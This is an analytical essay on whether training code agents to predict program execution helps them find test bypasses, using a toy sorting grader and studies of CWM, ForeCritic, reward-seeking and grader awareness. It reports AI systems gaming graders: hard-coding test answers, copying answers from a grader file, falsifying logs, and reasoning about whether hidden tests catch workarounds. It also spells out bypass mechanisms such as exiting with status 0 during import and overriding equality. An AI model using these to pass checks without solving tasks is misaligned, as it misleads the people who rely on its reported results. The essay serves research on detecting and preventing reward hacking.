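# Test-harness modelling in code agents: does learning to predict graders make test bypasses easier to find?

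## How code agents are graded and how a wrong program can pass

A code agent is a language model that writes, edits and runs code to complete a task. Developers mostly grade these agents by running tests on the code they submit, and many also use the results in training, rewarding the agent when its code passes. Developers have begun to train language models to predict what programs do when they run, for example by using step-by-step records of execution. Because the tests and the software that runs them are also programs, an agent with this skill might be capable of test-harness modelling, which means predicting what verdict a particular grader will give a particular submission, and why.

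The agent works in a loop. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests 13 models, each model receives a task description, then repeatedly issues a command to a shell or a Python interpreter and reads the output until it finishes or fifteen minutes run out. The files it leaves behind are its submission.

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the answer. In Python, the check is often a single line that starts with `assert`, followed by a condition. Real Python's tutorial *Python's assert* explains that the program continues if the condition is true, and Python raises an error if it is false. The test harness is the code that loads a submission, runs the tests on it and reports the result. The grader is the harness together with the rule that turns its report into a score, and the verdict is the grader's output, pass or fail.

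In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For chat models, the score often comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as replacing that second model with a grader or a set of unit tests. *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework for agents that use tools, gives a reward of 1 if the run ends normally and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

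A common way to train a model on these ones and zeros is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm normalizes each reward against the others in the group, as described in the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). The standard form subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight attempts pass, each pass scores +1 and each failure −1. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If only one passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that pass scores about +2.6. A rare pass on a hard task is therefore strongly reinforced, however the program achieved it. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a binary reward is the same for attempts of very different debugging quality.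 A binary reward also doesn't distinguish a program that solves the task from one that passes without solving it.

### A toy grader, link by link

The task is to write a function, `sort_list`, that returns the numbers in a list in ascending order. The agent puts it in a file called `solution.py`. The test file, `test_solution.py`, has two assertions:

```python
from solution import sort_list

assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
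assert sort_list([5, 4]) == [4, 5]
```

The runner starts a fresh Python process on that file. It then looks at the exit status, a whole number that a process leaves behind when it ends, and pays reward 1 if that number is 0:

```python
import subprocess, sys

result = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "test_solution.py"])
reward = 1 if result.returncode == 0 else 0
```

Suppose the agent submits an honest answer, a function whose only line is `return sorted(xs)`, which uses Python's built-in sort. Turning that file into a reward takes seven steps, and the grader's designer relies on an unchecked assumption at each one.

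1. Python loads `solution.py`, because the first line of the test file imports it. Loading a file means running it: according to the Python documentation, a module can hold executable statements as well as function definitions, and Python executes them on first import. The designer trusts that this file does nothing on import except define `sort_list`.
2. The test calls `sort_list([3, 1, 2])`. The designer trusts that the function works out its answer from the list and then hands control back to the test.
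3. Python compares the returned value with `[1, 2, 3]`. The meaning of `==` is not fixed in Python, since a type of object can carry its own rule for equality, and the returned object came from the submission. The designer trusts that it is an ordinary list.
4. The outcome goes on record. In the toy grader the record is only silence, because a true assertion leaves no mark. The designer trusts that no error means both assertions ran and held. Larger frameworks keep a real record. The Python documentation's *unittest* page explains that its special assertion methods exist so that the runner can collect every result and produce a report, and there the designer has to trust the code that writes the report.
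5. The process ends. With no error outstanding, Python exits with status 0, where an uncaught error would have produced a nonzero status. But 0 is also what Python returns when a program simply quits: on the Python documentation's *sys* page it is the default for the exit function, and shells count it as "successful termination". The designer trusts that the process got to the end of the test file.
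6. The runner reads the status. The Python documentation for this step is careful: a 0 "typically" indicates that the process ran successfully. That is a fact about the process, and the designer trusts that it is also a fact about the tests. The list in pytest's *Exit codes* (pytest is a widely used test runner) is finer, with 0 for all tests collected and passed, 1 for some failed, and 5 for no tests found. The toy grader has no such code, and an empty test file would earn full reward.
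7. The runner pays reward 1. The designer trusts that two short lists can stand in for every list.

All seven assumptions depend on the test file and the runner still being the ones the designer wrote, and they may not be. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, puts each agent in a folder much like the toy one, with a `solution.py`, a file of test cases and a `test.py` that runs them. The agent can edit any of these files. Five familiar kinds of test bypass (early process exit, overridden equality methods, patched test configuration, edited tests and special-cased outputs) each work because one of the assumptions above is false.

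Graders used in real training can be just as easy to fool. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) defines its evaluator as a function that takes a submission and a set of test cases and returns 0 or 1. The evaluator puts the agent's files in a shared directory, adds a test file and runs pytest. The paper calls this evaluator leaky because pytest executes code the model wrote and loads other files the model supplied, and concludes that a pass is not by itself evidence of a solution.

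### Verdict and correctness

Correctness is whether a submission does what the task asks, whatever the verdict. The two can come apart in either direction.

| | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | `return sorted(xs)` | `return sorted(xs)` again, but the second assertion has a typo and expects `[5, 4]` |
| Wrong program | A function that returns every whole number from the smallest item to the largest: right on both test lists, wrong on `[10, 2]` | A function that returns the list unchanged |

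The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same separation as a formula. The proxy gap is Δ = r⋆ − r̃, where r⋆ is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy used in training. In the toy case, if a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is 0 when the verdict is right, −1 when a wrong program passes, and +1 when a correct program fails. The survey links the danger to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A verdict that tracks correctness well among ordinary submissions can track it badly among submissions that training has selected for passing.

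Both kinds of error occur in graders that people use. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building training environments from existing code, cites EvalPlus, whose enlarged test suites exposed wrong programs that the original suites had missed. It also cites PatchDiff, which documents incorrect patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The problem is probably worse in training data, because automated pipelines build most of it and, as *SWE-RM* (2025) notes, nobody checks the quality of the resulting unit tests.

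*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such pipeline, which builds tasks from merged changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It splits each change into the fix and its tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the tests as a grader only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This checks the grader on only two programs. The Qwen Team say that the check does not guarantee that the tests match the instructions, and they found tests that checked something unrelated to the stated task or hard-coded a typographical error as the expected output. Training with such tests reinforces wrong behaviour when an incorrect program passes, and penalises correct programs that fail.

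A test that rejects correct programs may also push agents towards bypasses. Nine of the 154 problems that Gabor and colleagues used were ambiguous, either because the grader accepted only one of several valid answers or because some test cases broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers in 44.4% of cases on those nine problems, against 0.7% on the other 145. For Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 33.3% and 2.1%. Nine problems are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the direction fits the arithmetic of GRPO. If the tests reject every correct program, only bypasses can pass, and the first one to turn up gets the +2.6.

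### Reward hacking, hidden tests and hack rate

A test bypass is a submission or action that earns a passing verdict without a correct solution. Reward hacking is the broader term for earning reward through a flaw in how it is measured, and a test bypass during training is one case. Neither definition depends on intent, so the function in the table that fills in whole numbers is a test bypass whether the agent aimed it at the two assertions or misunderstood sorting. The Qwen Team reserve "reward hacking" for agents that actively exploit something, such as a copy of the original fix on the internet, and treat a pass that results from thin tests as an ordinary false positive. This distinction is important for judging an agent's disposition, but it can't be drawn from the verdict, which is 1 in both cases.

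Some behaviour does not fit the table. In one of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log file. It found a grader file that contained the answers and copied them. The output was correct but the run was still an exploit, which is why Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately. Exploitation rates for the 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025, ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

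The usual defence against a program that fits only the visible tests is to use some hidden tests, which the agent cannot read while it works. Gabor and colleagues hold out 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten. Hidden tests repair the seventh link but not the first six. In the toy grader, one hidden assertion on `[10, 2]` would catch the function that fills in whole numbers. It would not catch a submission that quits with status 0 while Python is loading it, because the runner would still read 0 even though no assertion, hidden or visible, had run.

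The hack rate is the share of submissions that pass the training grader but fail a trusted, fuller one, so it depends heavily on the trusted grader. Hu and colleagues built a strict evaluator that reuses the same test inputs without pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly and compares the answers as text. This blocks early exits and doctored equality checks but not memorized answers. In one of their two training settings, Hu and colleagues attribute most of the Qwen models' passes on the strict evaluator to hard-coded answers. A hack rate based on hidden tests alone would catch memorized answers but miss early exits and doctored equality checks.

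A submission that passes one grader and fails another has not necessarily exploited anything. Gabor and colleagues saw legitimate solutions fail a single held-out test because they were slow or missed an edge case. In three cases, they also saw Claude Code pass both the visible and held-out tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not proof of hacking. Hu and colleagues therefore count a submission as a confirmed hack only when it passes the leaky evaluator, fails the strict one, and contains code that a detector recognizes as one of three known mechanisms. The detector requirement removes false alarms but misses hacks that use any other mechanism.

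Papers also use different denominators. Suppose 40 of 100 submissions pass the training grader and 10 of those fail the trusted one. The rate is 10% of all submissions, as Hu and colleagues count it, or 25% of passing submissions, as *Countdown-Code* counts it. Counting only passing submissions is useful because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise look honest. Published rates often can't be compared without checking their denominators.

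An agent that could predict a grader's verdict would know which of the seven assumptions fail before it submitted anything. Does training a code agent to predict what programs do when they run also make it better at finding submissions that pass the tests without solving the task? If so, will the agent submit what it finds, or can developers use the same skill to check code and repair graders?

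## What execution-prediction training teaches a model to predict

Execution-prediction training trains a model to predict outputs, traces or environment responses from code and actions. Developers run some code, record what happened as text, and train the model to continue the code with that text. Some of these records cover far more of a grader than others. The table orders four prediction targets by how many of the toy grader's seven steps they cover.

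| Target | Example on the sorting task | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a function | `sort_list([3, 1, 2])` returns `[1, 2, 3]` | The call (step 2) |
| Line-by-line trace | Each line that runs inside `sort_list`, with the variables at that point | The call, plus the comparison and its outcome if the traced function is a test (steps 2 to 4) |
| Response of the environment | Running `test_solution.py` and printing the exit status gives `0` | Loading to exit status, as printed text (steps 1 to 5) |
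| Score | This `solution.py` will earn reward 1 | All seven, as one number |

The main example of such training is CWM (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model with openly released weights. It is a code world model, meaning it is trained to predict how a program or computing environment changes as code runs. Its training uses outputs, traces and environment responses. Score prediction comes from separate work on agents that build machine-learning programs.

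In output prediction, the model is given a function and an input and predicts the return value. CruxEval, a benchmark the Meta team uses, presents each problem as an assertion with the right-hand side missing, such as `assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == ??`. This resembles a line from a test file, but the model must always supply the value that makes the assertion true, whereas an assertion in a grader already contains the expected value and may fail.

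A trace adds the path from the input to the return value. An environment response omits most of that path but adds what happens around the function. In the sorting task, the terminal prints only `0` for the honest answer. For a function that returns the list unchanged, it prints an error message ending in `AssertionError`, then `1`. A submission that quits while Python is loading it also produces `0`, and predicting that requires knowledge of loading and exit codes, but not of sorting. A score covers every step, but a reward of 1 doesn't show which steps produced it. Targets further down the table cover more of the grader but show less of how it works.

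### CWM's traces

Meta trained CWM in four stages. The first, general pre-training, used 8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mostly English text, about 30% of it code. Meta added the world-model data in the second stage, mid-training, where it made up 30% of the 5 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion including repeats. Meta then used supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of instructions and worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on 172 billion tokens.

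Most of the traces come from single functions. The Meta team collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them by automated random testing and by prompting another language model. They recorded the runs of over 120 million functions. They also traced 33,000 programs that a Llama model had written for programming contests, drawn from a pool balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. For another 75 million examples, a Qwen model rewrote function traces as plain-language descriptions, and the team discarded any rewrite that ended in a different output from the real run.

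A smaller set of traces comes from real unit tests. Meta built over 35,000 executable repository images, each a snapshot of a software project with the dependencies for its code and tests installed. The team traced the tests in more than 21,000 of these and, including older versions of the same projects, ended up with about 70,000 traced versions. McMilin (2026), one of CWM's developers, explains in the slides *Code execution for Code World Model training* that a trace needs inputs, and that inputs that exercise much of the code are hard to invent but already exist in a project's own tests. Because the tests are used as a source of inputs, it doesn't much matter whether they pass.

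To record these runs, the team added code to `conftest.py`, a configuration file that pytest loads automatically, to turn on a tracer for each test function. They then split the recordings into function-level episodes. When one function called another, they randomly either kept the inner call in the same episode or gave it its own. The model sees only the source code needed for the episode, so a single example is unlikely to cover everything from loading a submission to the exit status of the process. Pytest's own bookkeeping is probably missing too, because it happens outside the test function.

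The format is easiest to see on a short function. This is the wrong answer from the toy task that fills in whole numbers:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    lo = min(xs)
    hi = max(xs)
    return list(range(lo, hi + 1))
```

CWM's prompt contains the source code, with a comment that marks where the trace starts. The model then predicts a series of frames. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, with CWM's separator symbols replaced by table columns, the frames are:

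| Frame | Local variables | Line of code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | `{"xs": "[3, 1, 2]"}` | `def sort_list(xs):` | |
| line | `{"xs": ".."}` | `lo = min(xs)` | |
| line | `{"xs": "..", "lo": "1"}` | `hi = max(xs)` | |
| line | `{"xs": "..", "lo": "..", "hi": "3"}` | `return list(range(lo, hi + 1))` | |
| return | | `return list(range(lo, hi + 1))` | `"[1, 2, 3]"` |

Each frame shows the local variables just before a line runs, followed by the line. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed since the previous frame. An exception frame shows the error that a line raised. Developers can skip the intermediate frames and ask CWM for the return value directly, but it is much less accurate that way.

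On `[10, 2]` the trace has the same shape and ends in the whole numbers from 2 to 10. This mistake would appear only in the trace of a test, such as one containing `assert sort_list([10, 2]) == [2, 10]`, where an exception frame would follow the assertion. Such frames are probably rare in the repository data, because one of Meta's two methods for building the images used an agent whose job included getting a significant number of the tests to pass.

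*CWM* includes a demonstration in which the model infers a function from assertions. The prompt gives four assertions about a function whose source is missing, including `f(2, 2) == 4` and `f(3, 7) == 10`, and the model has to predict the trace of `f(5, 5)`. It predicts a function that adds its two arguments and returns 10. This is a sensible guess, but other functions would also satisfy the four assertions, as is true of the toy grader's two.

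### What the traces leave out

The Meta team disregarded global variables and external side effects when they turned raw recordings into training examples. A global variable belongs to the whole module, and an external side effect is a change outside the program's own variables, such as writing to a file. If `sort_list` also wrote to a log file, the trace would show that the code for writing ran, but no later frame would show that the file had changed.

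These traces leave out much of what a grader's designer has to trust, including the contents of the test file, the record of which tests passed and the exit status of the process, because none of these are local variables of the submitted function. A model trained only on these traces would have good information about what a function returns but very little about what it does to the program that called it. CWM's pre-training text also includes a great deal of ordinary code, and its agent data shows some side effects as they appear in a terminal.

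### The agent trajectories

The agent data consists of 3 million trajectories, which are records of a language model working on a repository through shell commands and file edits. Of these, 45% start from a planted bug. For example, if a correct `sort_list` stores the sorted list in `ys` and returns `ys`, the Meta team's pipeline might delete the return statement, so that the function returns `None`, and confirm that the tests now fail. It then instructs an agent to inspect the function, run its unit tests and fix the bug. The other 55% start from real GitHub issues, with the project set back to its state before the fix.

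CWM trains on both sides of this exchange, so it learns to predict the agent's commands and the environment's replies. The replies are rather repetitive, and training ignores a random half of them. McMilin defines the state here as the printed output of the shell session, including the state of the file system. If the agent edits `solution.py` and runs the tests, the model next has to predict the test output. Predicting that output is much closer to predicting a verdict than anything in the function traces. One of her slides on agent traces also lists a reward, 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, but her slide on the trajectories Meta generated for mid-training lists only a starting state, actions and observations.

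The *CWM* team kept trajectories whether or not the agent solved the task, because they wanted the model to learn how the environment responds in general. This is the right choice for verdict prediction, since a model trained only on successful repairs would see too few failing tests. However, trajectories in which an agent made the tests pass by weakening them could also stay in the data, along with the passing output. *CWM* doesn't report how many such cases there were, and the team may not have looked for them.

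Meta compared the datasets on smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. Adding traces to a mix that already included data from GitHub code changes raised accuracy on CruxEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, stayed about the same (18.6% before, 18.4% after). Then adding the agent trajectories raised that share to 22.1% and made the model better at predicting the text of agent runs, while CruxEval accuracy barely changed. With only one model per mix, I would trust the 29-point gain much more than the 3.7-point one. Still, learning to trace functions and learning to act in a repository look like fairly separate skills at this scale.

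### CWM's reinforcement learning

In the last stage, updates from CWM's new attempts ignore the tokens that the environment produced and train the model only to choose actions that score well. Some prediction training remains, because a third of the data at this stage comes from the fine-tuning mix, which includes some mid-training data. According to *CWM*, teaching prediction first helps because agents that already know the environment "can focus on learning which actions lead to rewards". That reasoning would apply equally to actions that earn the reward without solving the task.

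At first, 40% of the tasks were software issues, 40% were programming contest problems and 20% were mathematics. On a software issue, the agent has a shell and editing tools, takes up to 128 turns, and submits a patch (a file of code changes). The reward is 1 if all the hidden tests pass. If any test fails, the grader compares the patch with the reference fix, and the reward is 0 if their similarity is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. This comparison steers the model towards the right part of the code and provides some signal on issues it can't yet solve. It doesn't prevent test bypasses, because a patch that passes the hidden tests gets 1 regardless of how similar it is to the reference fix.

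McMilin describes turning the hidden tests into a reward with scripts, written for each repository, that read the printed log of the test run and list every test as passed or failed. Unlike the toy grader, which uses an exit status, this kind of grader relies on printed text, so its designer has to assume that the text came from the tests.

CWM uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With eight attempts per task and rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a pass scores +0.5 if half the attempts pass and +0.875 if it is the only one (ignoring a further adjustment for length). A lone pass, including one that bypasses the tests, therefore gets 1.75 times the weight of a pass in a group where half succeed, compared with about 2.6 times under standard GRPO.

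The fine-tuned model had never solved 5,700 of the 12,600 software issues in the training set, despite at least 32 attempts at each. The team added the hidden test to the prompts for these issues, which raised the success rate from 0% to about 30%. They removed these hints after 14,125 training steps so that the model would learn to solve the issues without them.

That jump has two plausible explanations. A hidden test may require something the issue never mentions, in which case showing the test completes the instructions. McMilin cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, which found that 35.5% had tests strict enough to reject many working solutions. But a model that can read the test can also write code that fits the test's particular inputs. The 30% counts passes on the same test the model had just read, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.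 Either way, CWM was rewarded for a time for writing code while it could see part of its grader.

The *CWM* paper does not mention reward hacking, which is weak evidence that CWM found no bypasses. The closest problem it reports is that some trajectories full of gibberish still succeeded and training reinforced them, so the team began to reject any trajectory that contained such improbable text. The team also fed successful runs back into fine-tuning, choosing, for example, long runs that passed all the hidden tests without tool errors. An undetected bypass could meet that standard. In later slides, McMilin calls tasks of this kind "hackable" because an agent could search a project's history for the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training other agents, describes models doing this in its software environments.

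### World reward models

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting a whole run is wasteful if an agent building machine-learning programs only needs to know which program will score higher. These agents write many candidates, run each one to get a score, and keep the best. A single run can take hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model read two programs, reasoned about how each would train, and predicted which would score higher, so that the agent needed to run only that one. The predictions were not very good. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%.

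A world reward model takes a task and a set of candidate programs and estimates each program's chance of getting the best score, without reasoning about the run. Its training labels come from real runs.

Lee and colleagues first prove that predicting a program's run can't add information beyond what the task and code already contain. Suppose that, given everything in the task and code, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. Always choosing A is right 70% of the time. A world model that simulates both runs and chooses A 80% of the time is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. Because the simulation is computed from the same task and code, it can't do better than 70%. But the theorem compares ideal decision rules, and Lee and colleagues say that a real model with limited capacity may still benefit from reasoning through the steps.

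They next argue that errors accumulate. If a run has H stages and the model's prediction of each stage is off by at most ε, the bound on the error in the final score grows as H × ε, up to a maximum of 1. With 20 stages and an error of 0.01 at each, the bound is 0.2, not counting any mistake in judging the predicted result.

A model can also fit the irrelevant parts of a log at the expense of the part that matters. In their example, program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each log holds one bit for success and ten irrelevant bits, each of which has a 10% chance of being 1 for A and a 90% chance for B. If the model has to describe all eleven bits with a single rate, the best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16 for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85 for B, so it always chooses B. A large language model can give different tokens different probabilities, so the example shows only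 that the failure is possible. But test logs also consist mostly of progress lines, with very few lines that determine the verdict.

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs, labelled by which had scored higher when executed. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it picked the higher-scoring program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53–62% for general-purpose language models. On the 501 pairs in which it had seen neither program, it was right 71.5% of the time. It was more accurate when it was more confident, reaching 95.2% on the 38% of pairs where its confidence was highest.

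In three existing agents, ForeCritic cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original in two of the agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 in the third, although this is based on one run for each of ten tasks. The accuracy figures also don't show how much of the improvement comes from skipping the simulation, because ForeCritic had trained on real outcomes for these tasks, the general-purpose models had not, and the paper doesn't compare ForeCritic with a world model trained on the same 5,000 pairs.

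ForeCritic's input contains the task description, a report on the data and the two programs, but not the code that computes the score. It therefore learns about the grader only from the labels, which include any mistakes the grader makes. A world reward model trained on the toy grader's rewards would learn to give `return sorted(xs)` and the function that fills in whole numbers the same rating, because both earn a reward of 1.

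## What test-harness modelling is, and the argument that it is dual-use

Test-harness modelling means predicting what verdict a particular grader will give a particular submission, and why.

Let *a* be a submission, meaning everything an agent leaves behind when it stops, including any test files it has changed. V(a) is the verdict, pass or fail, and C(a) is correctness, true or false. Execution prediction estimates what *a* does when it runs. Test-harness modelling estimates V(a), which depends on the grader as well as on *a*. A test bypass is any *a* with V(a) = pass and C(a) = false. The toy sorting task has at least two:

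| Submission | What it does | V(a) | C(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return sorted(xs)` | Returns the numbers in order | pass | true |
| The function that fills in whole numbers | Returns every whole number from the smallest item to the largest | pass | false |
| A file that quits with status 0 while loading | Ends the process before any assertion runs | pass | false |
| `return xs` | Returns the list unchanged | fail | false |

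The two bypasses are hard to find for different reasons. It is easy to predict the verdict on the function that fills in whole numbers by working through two short lists, but to see that the function is wrong, you have to think of a list with a gap in it, such as `[10, 2]`. The file that quits is obviously not a sort, but predicting that it will pass requires knowing that the runner checks only the exit status.

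An agent that looks for a bypass on purpose therefore has to estimate both V(a) and C(a), but separate estimates aren't quite enough. If it gives a program a 90% chance of passing and an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that the program passes but is wrong could be anything from 10% to 20%. To narrow that range, the agent has to work out which inputs the program gets wrong and whether the grader tests any of them.

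An agent that submits whatever seems likely to pass, regardless of correctness, can end up submitting bypasses. This is fairly harmless on easy tasks but much less so on hard ones, where bypasses make up a larger share of the programs that pass. Suppose that one in a hundred of the agent's candidate programs is a bypass and that every correct program passes. If half the candidates are correct, about 2% of passes are bypasses. If only one in a hundred is correct, half of the passes are bypasses, and if the agent can't produce a correct program, all of them are.

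The "and why" in the definition matters because accuracy alone can mislead. If 90% of submissions pass, a model that always predicts a pass is right 90% of the time without having learned anything about the grader. A better check is to change the grader and see whether the predictions change with it. If the designer adds an assertion on `[10, 2]`, a model that has learned how the toy grader works should change its prediction from pass to fail for the function that fills in whole numbers. Its other three predictions should stay the same, including the pass for the file that quits. ForeCritic could not adjust its predictions this way because it never sees the scoring code.

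The check also requires submissions for which the grader's verdict is wrong. If the grader never made a mistake, predicting its verdict would be the same task as judging the code, and an experiment could not distinguish the two skills.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent guesses that the tests will include an empty list and makes sure that `sort_list([])` returns `[]`. The agent has predicted that a program without this behaviour would fail, which is a thin form of test-harness modelling. It isn't a bypass, since a correct sort has to handle an empty list anyway. But the same kind of guess can lead to a bypass. An agent might conclude that the tests contain no repeated numbers and leave in a bug that drops repeats. The function that fills in whole numbers has this bug, and turns `[2, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3]`.

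Reading a test to learn the output format is similar. The sorting task doesn't fully specify whether the answer must be a Python list or could be a tuple, another type of sequence. Python treats `(1, 2, 3)` and `[1, 2, 3]` as unequal, so an agent that reads the assertions and returns a list has used a fact about the grader to pass. The program is still correct, because the test only supplied a detail missing from the instructions. But if the second assertion contains a typo and expects `[5, 4]`, an agent that follows the test in the same way produces a bypass. Its reasoning about the grader is equally good in both cases, and only the task description makes one answer right and the other wrong. Where the description is too vague to do that, C(a) has no definite value and there is no fact about whether the submission is a bypass.

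An agent that fixes only what the visible tests cover can produce a bypass without any test-harness modelling. For example, if `sort_list` returns its input unchanged, the agent might run the tests, see `[3, 1, 2]` come back unsorted, and change the function to move the first number to the end. Now `[3, 1, 2]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]` and `[5, 4]` becomes `[4, 5]`, so both assertions pass and the agent stops. The function is still wrong, since it turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 1]`. The agent never had to predict a verdict, because it could run the tests and read the result. Counting bypasses is therefore a poor way to measure test-harness modelling when agents can run the grader themselves.

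An agent can also learn a bypass by rote. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds `pytest.mark.skip`, a marker that tells pytest not to run a test, to difficult tests without reasoning about how it earns reward. This habit works on a grader that counts only failures, and there the agent looks the same as one that models the harness. The difference would show if someone switched to the toy grader, which runs the test file as plain Python, so the marker has no effect. An agent with a model of the harness would then leave the marker out, while an agent that had only learned the habit would still add it.

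### Evaluation awareness, metagaming and reward-seeking

Evaluation awareness is knowing that one is in a test. An agent can have it without knowing how the test works, so it could recognise `sort_list` as an exercise but not know that the runner reads an exit status. An agent could also predict the verdict of `test_solution.py` without knowing whether the file belongs to a benchmark, a training run or a customer's project.

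In a March 2026 post, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a broader category of reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without judging whether it is in training, evaluation or real use, and it can be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes a model that recognises a test of its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction.

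Test-harness modelling differs from metagaming in two ways. It is a skill, so an agent that predicts the harness wrongly is worse at it. And OpenAI's definition of metagaming excludes scenarios that openly supply all the available information about feedback, but test-harness modelling can occur in them. If a task comes with its complete `test.py` and an agent works out what that file will accept, the agent is modelling the harness but not metagaming.

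Reward-seeking is a disposition. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research define a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a partly trained OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number but returned 4 after seeing a stray block of metadata that showed a grader rewarding even numbers.

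To measure the disposition, they fine-tune two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented documents such as papers and news articles. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the rate in the second's. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap, and one that follows neither has a gap near zero. The second copy is necessary because a model trained on documents about comprehensions might write more of them for other reasons, such as inferring that users like them too.

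Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer. To check the method, they also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its mean gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less strongly.

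Neither copy had to work out anything about a grader's code, because the documents supplied the grader's preference. A model could have a gap of 86 points and be unable to trace a test file, while another could predict verdicts very accurately with no tendency to use them for anything except answering a developer's question. An agent that hunts for bypasses on its own needs both the skill and something like the disposition, and measuring one does not measure the other.

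### Reasoning about graders in frontier models

OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how its environments scored or monitored it as capabilities training went on. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which consisted of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming, the broader category of reasoning about scoring or monitoring, rose on both. This is a good reason to keep metagaming separate from suspicion of an alignment test.

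Some of this reasoning comes close to test-harness modelling. One environment gives the model a software task it can't complete and checks whether it falsely claims success. There, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted and whether they would catch its way around the requirements. In another environment, it speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge believability or might look for keywords. It also searched its environment for an assumed grader more often as training went on. These figures show how often the model thought about graders, but OpenAI didn't measure whether its guesses about them were right.

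Later training nearly eliminated written metagaming in some environments and reduced it only slightly in others. On the impossible coding task, metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples at the end of capabilities training and in 58.3% with the released o3. In an environment that tests whether the model will falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing the reasoning down.

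Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a search for reasoning about graders that the model doesn't write down. It separates nominal grader awareness, in which the model only notes that a grader exists, from exploitative grader awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each coding transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's internal activations at each token into a written description. A Claude model then judged from these descriptions whether the transcript showed grader awareness, and which kind.

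Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit the grader, and found exploitative awareness almost exclusively in the high-risk group. Its charts show the rates, which Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on a company blog, reads as follows:

| Setting | Any grader awareness | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk coding environments | about 24% of episodes | about 6% |
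| Low-risk coding environments | about 3% | 0.5% |
| Real use | about 3% | not given |

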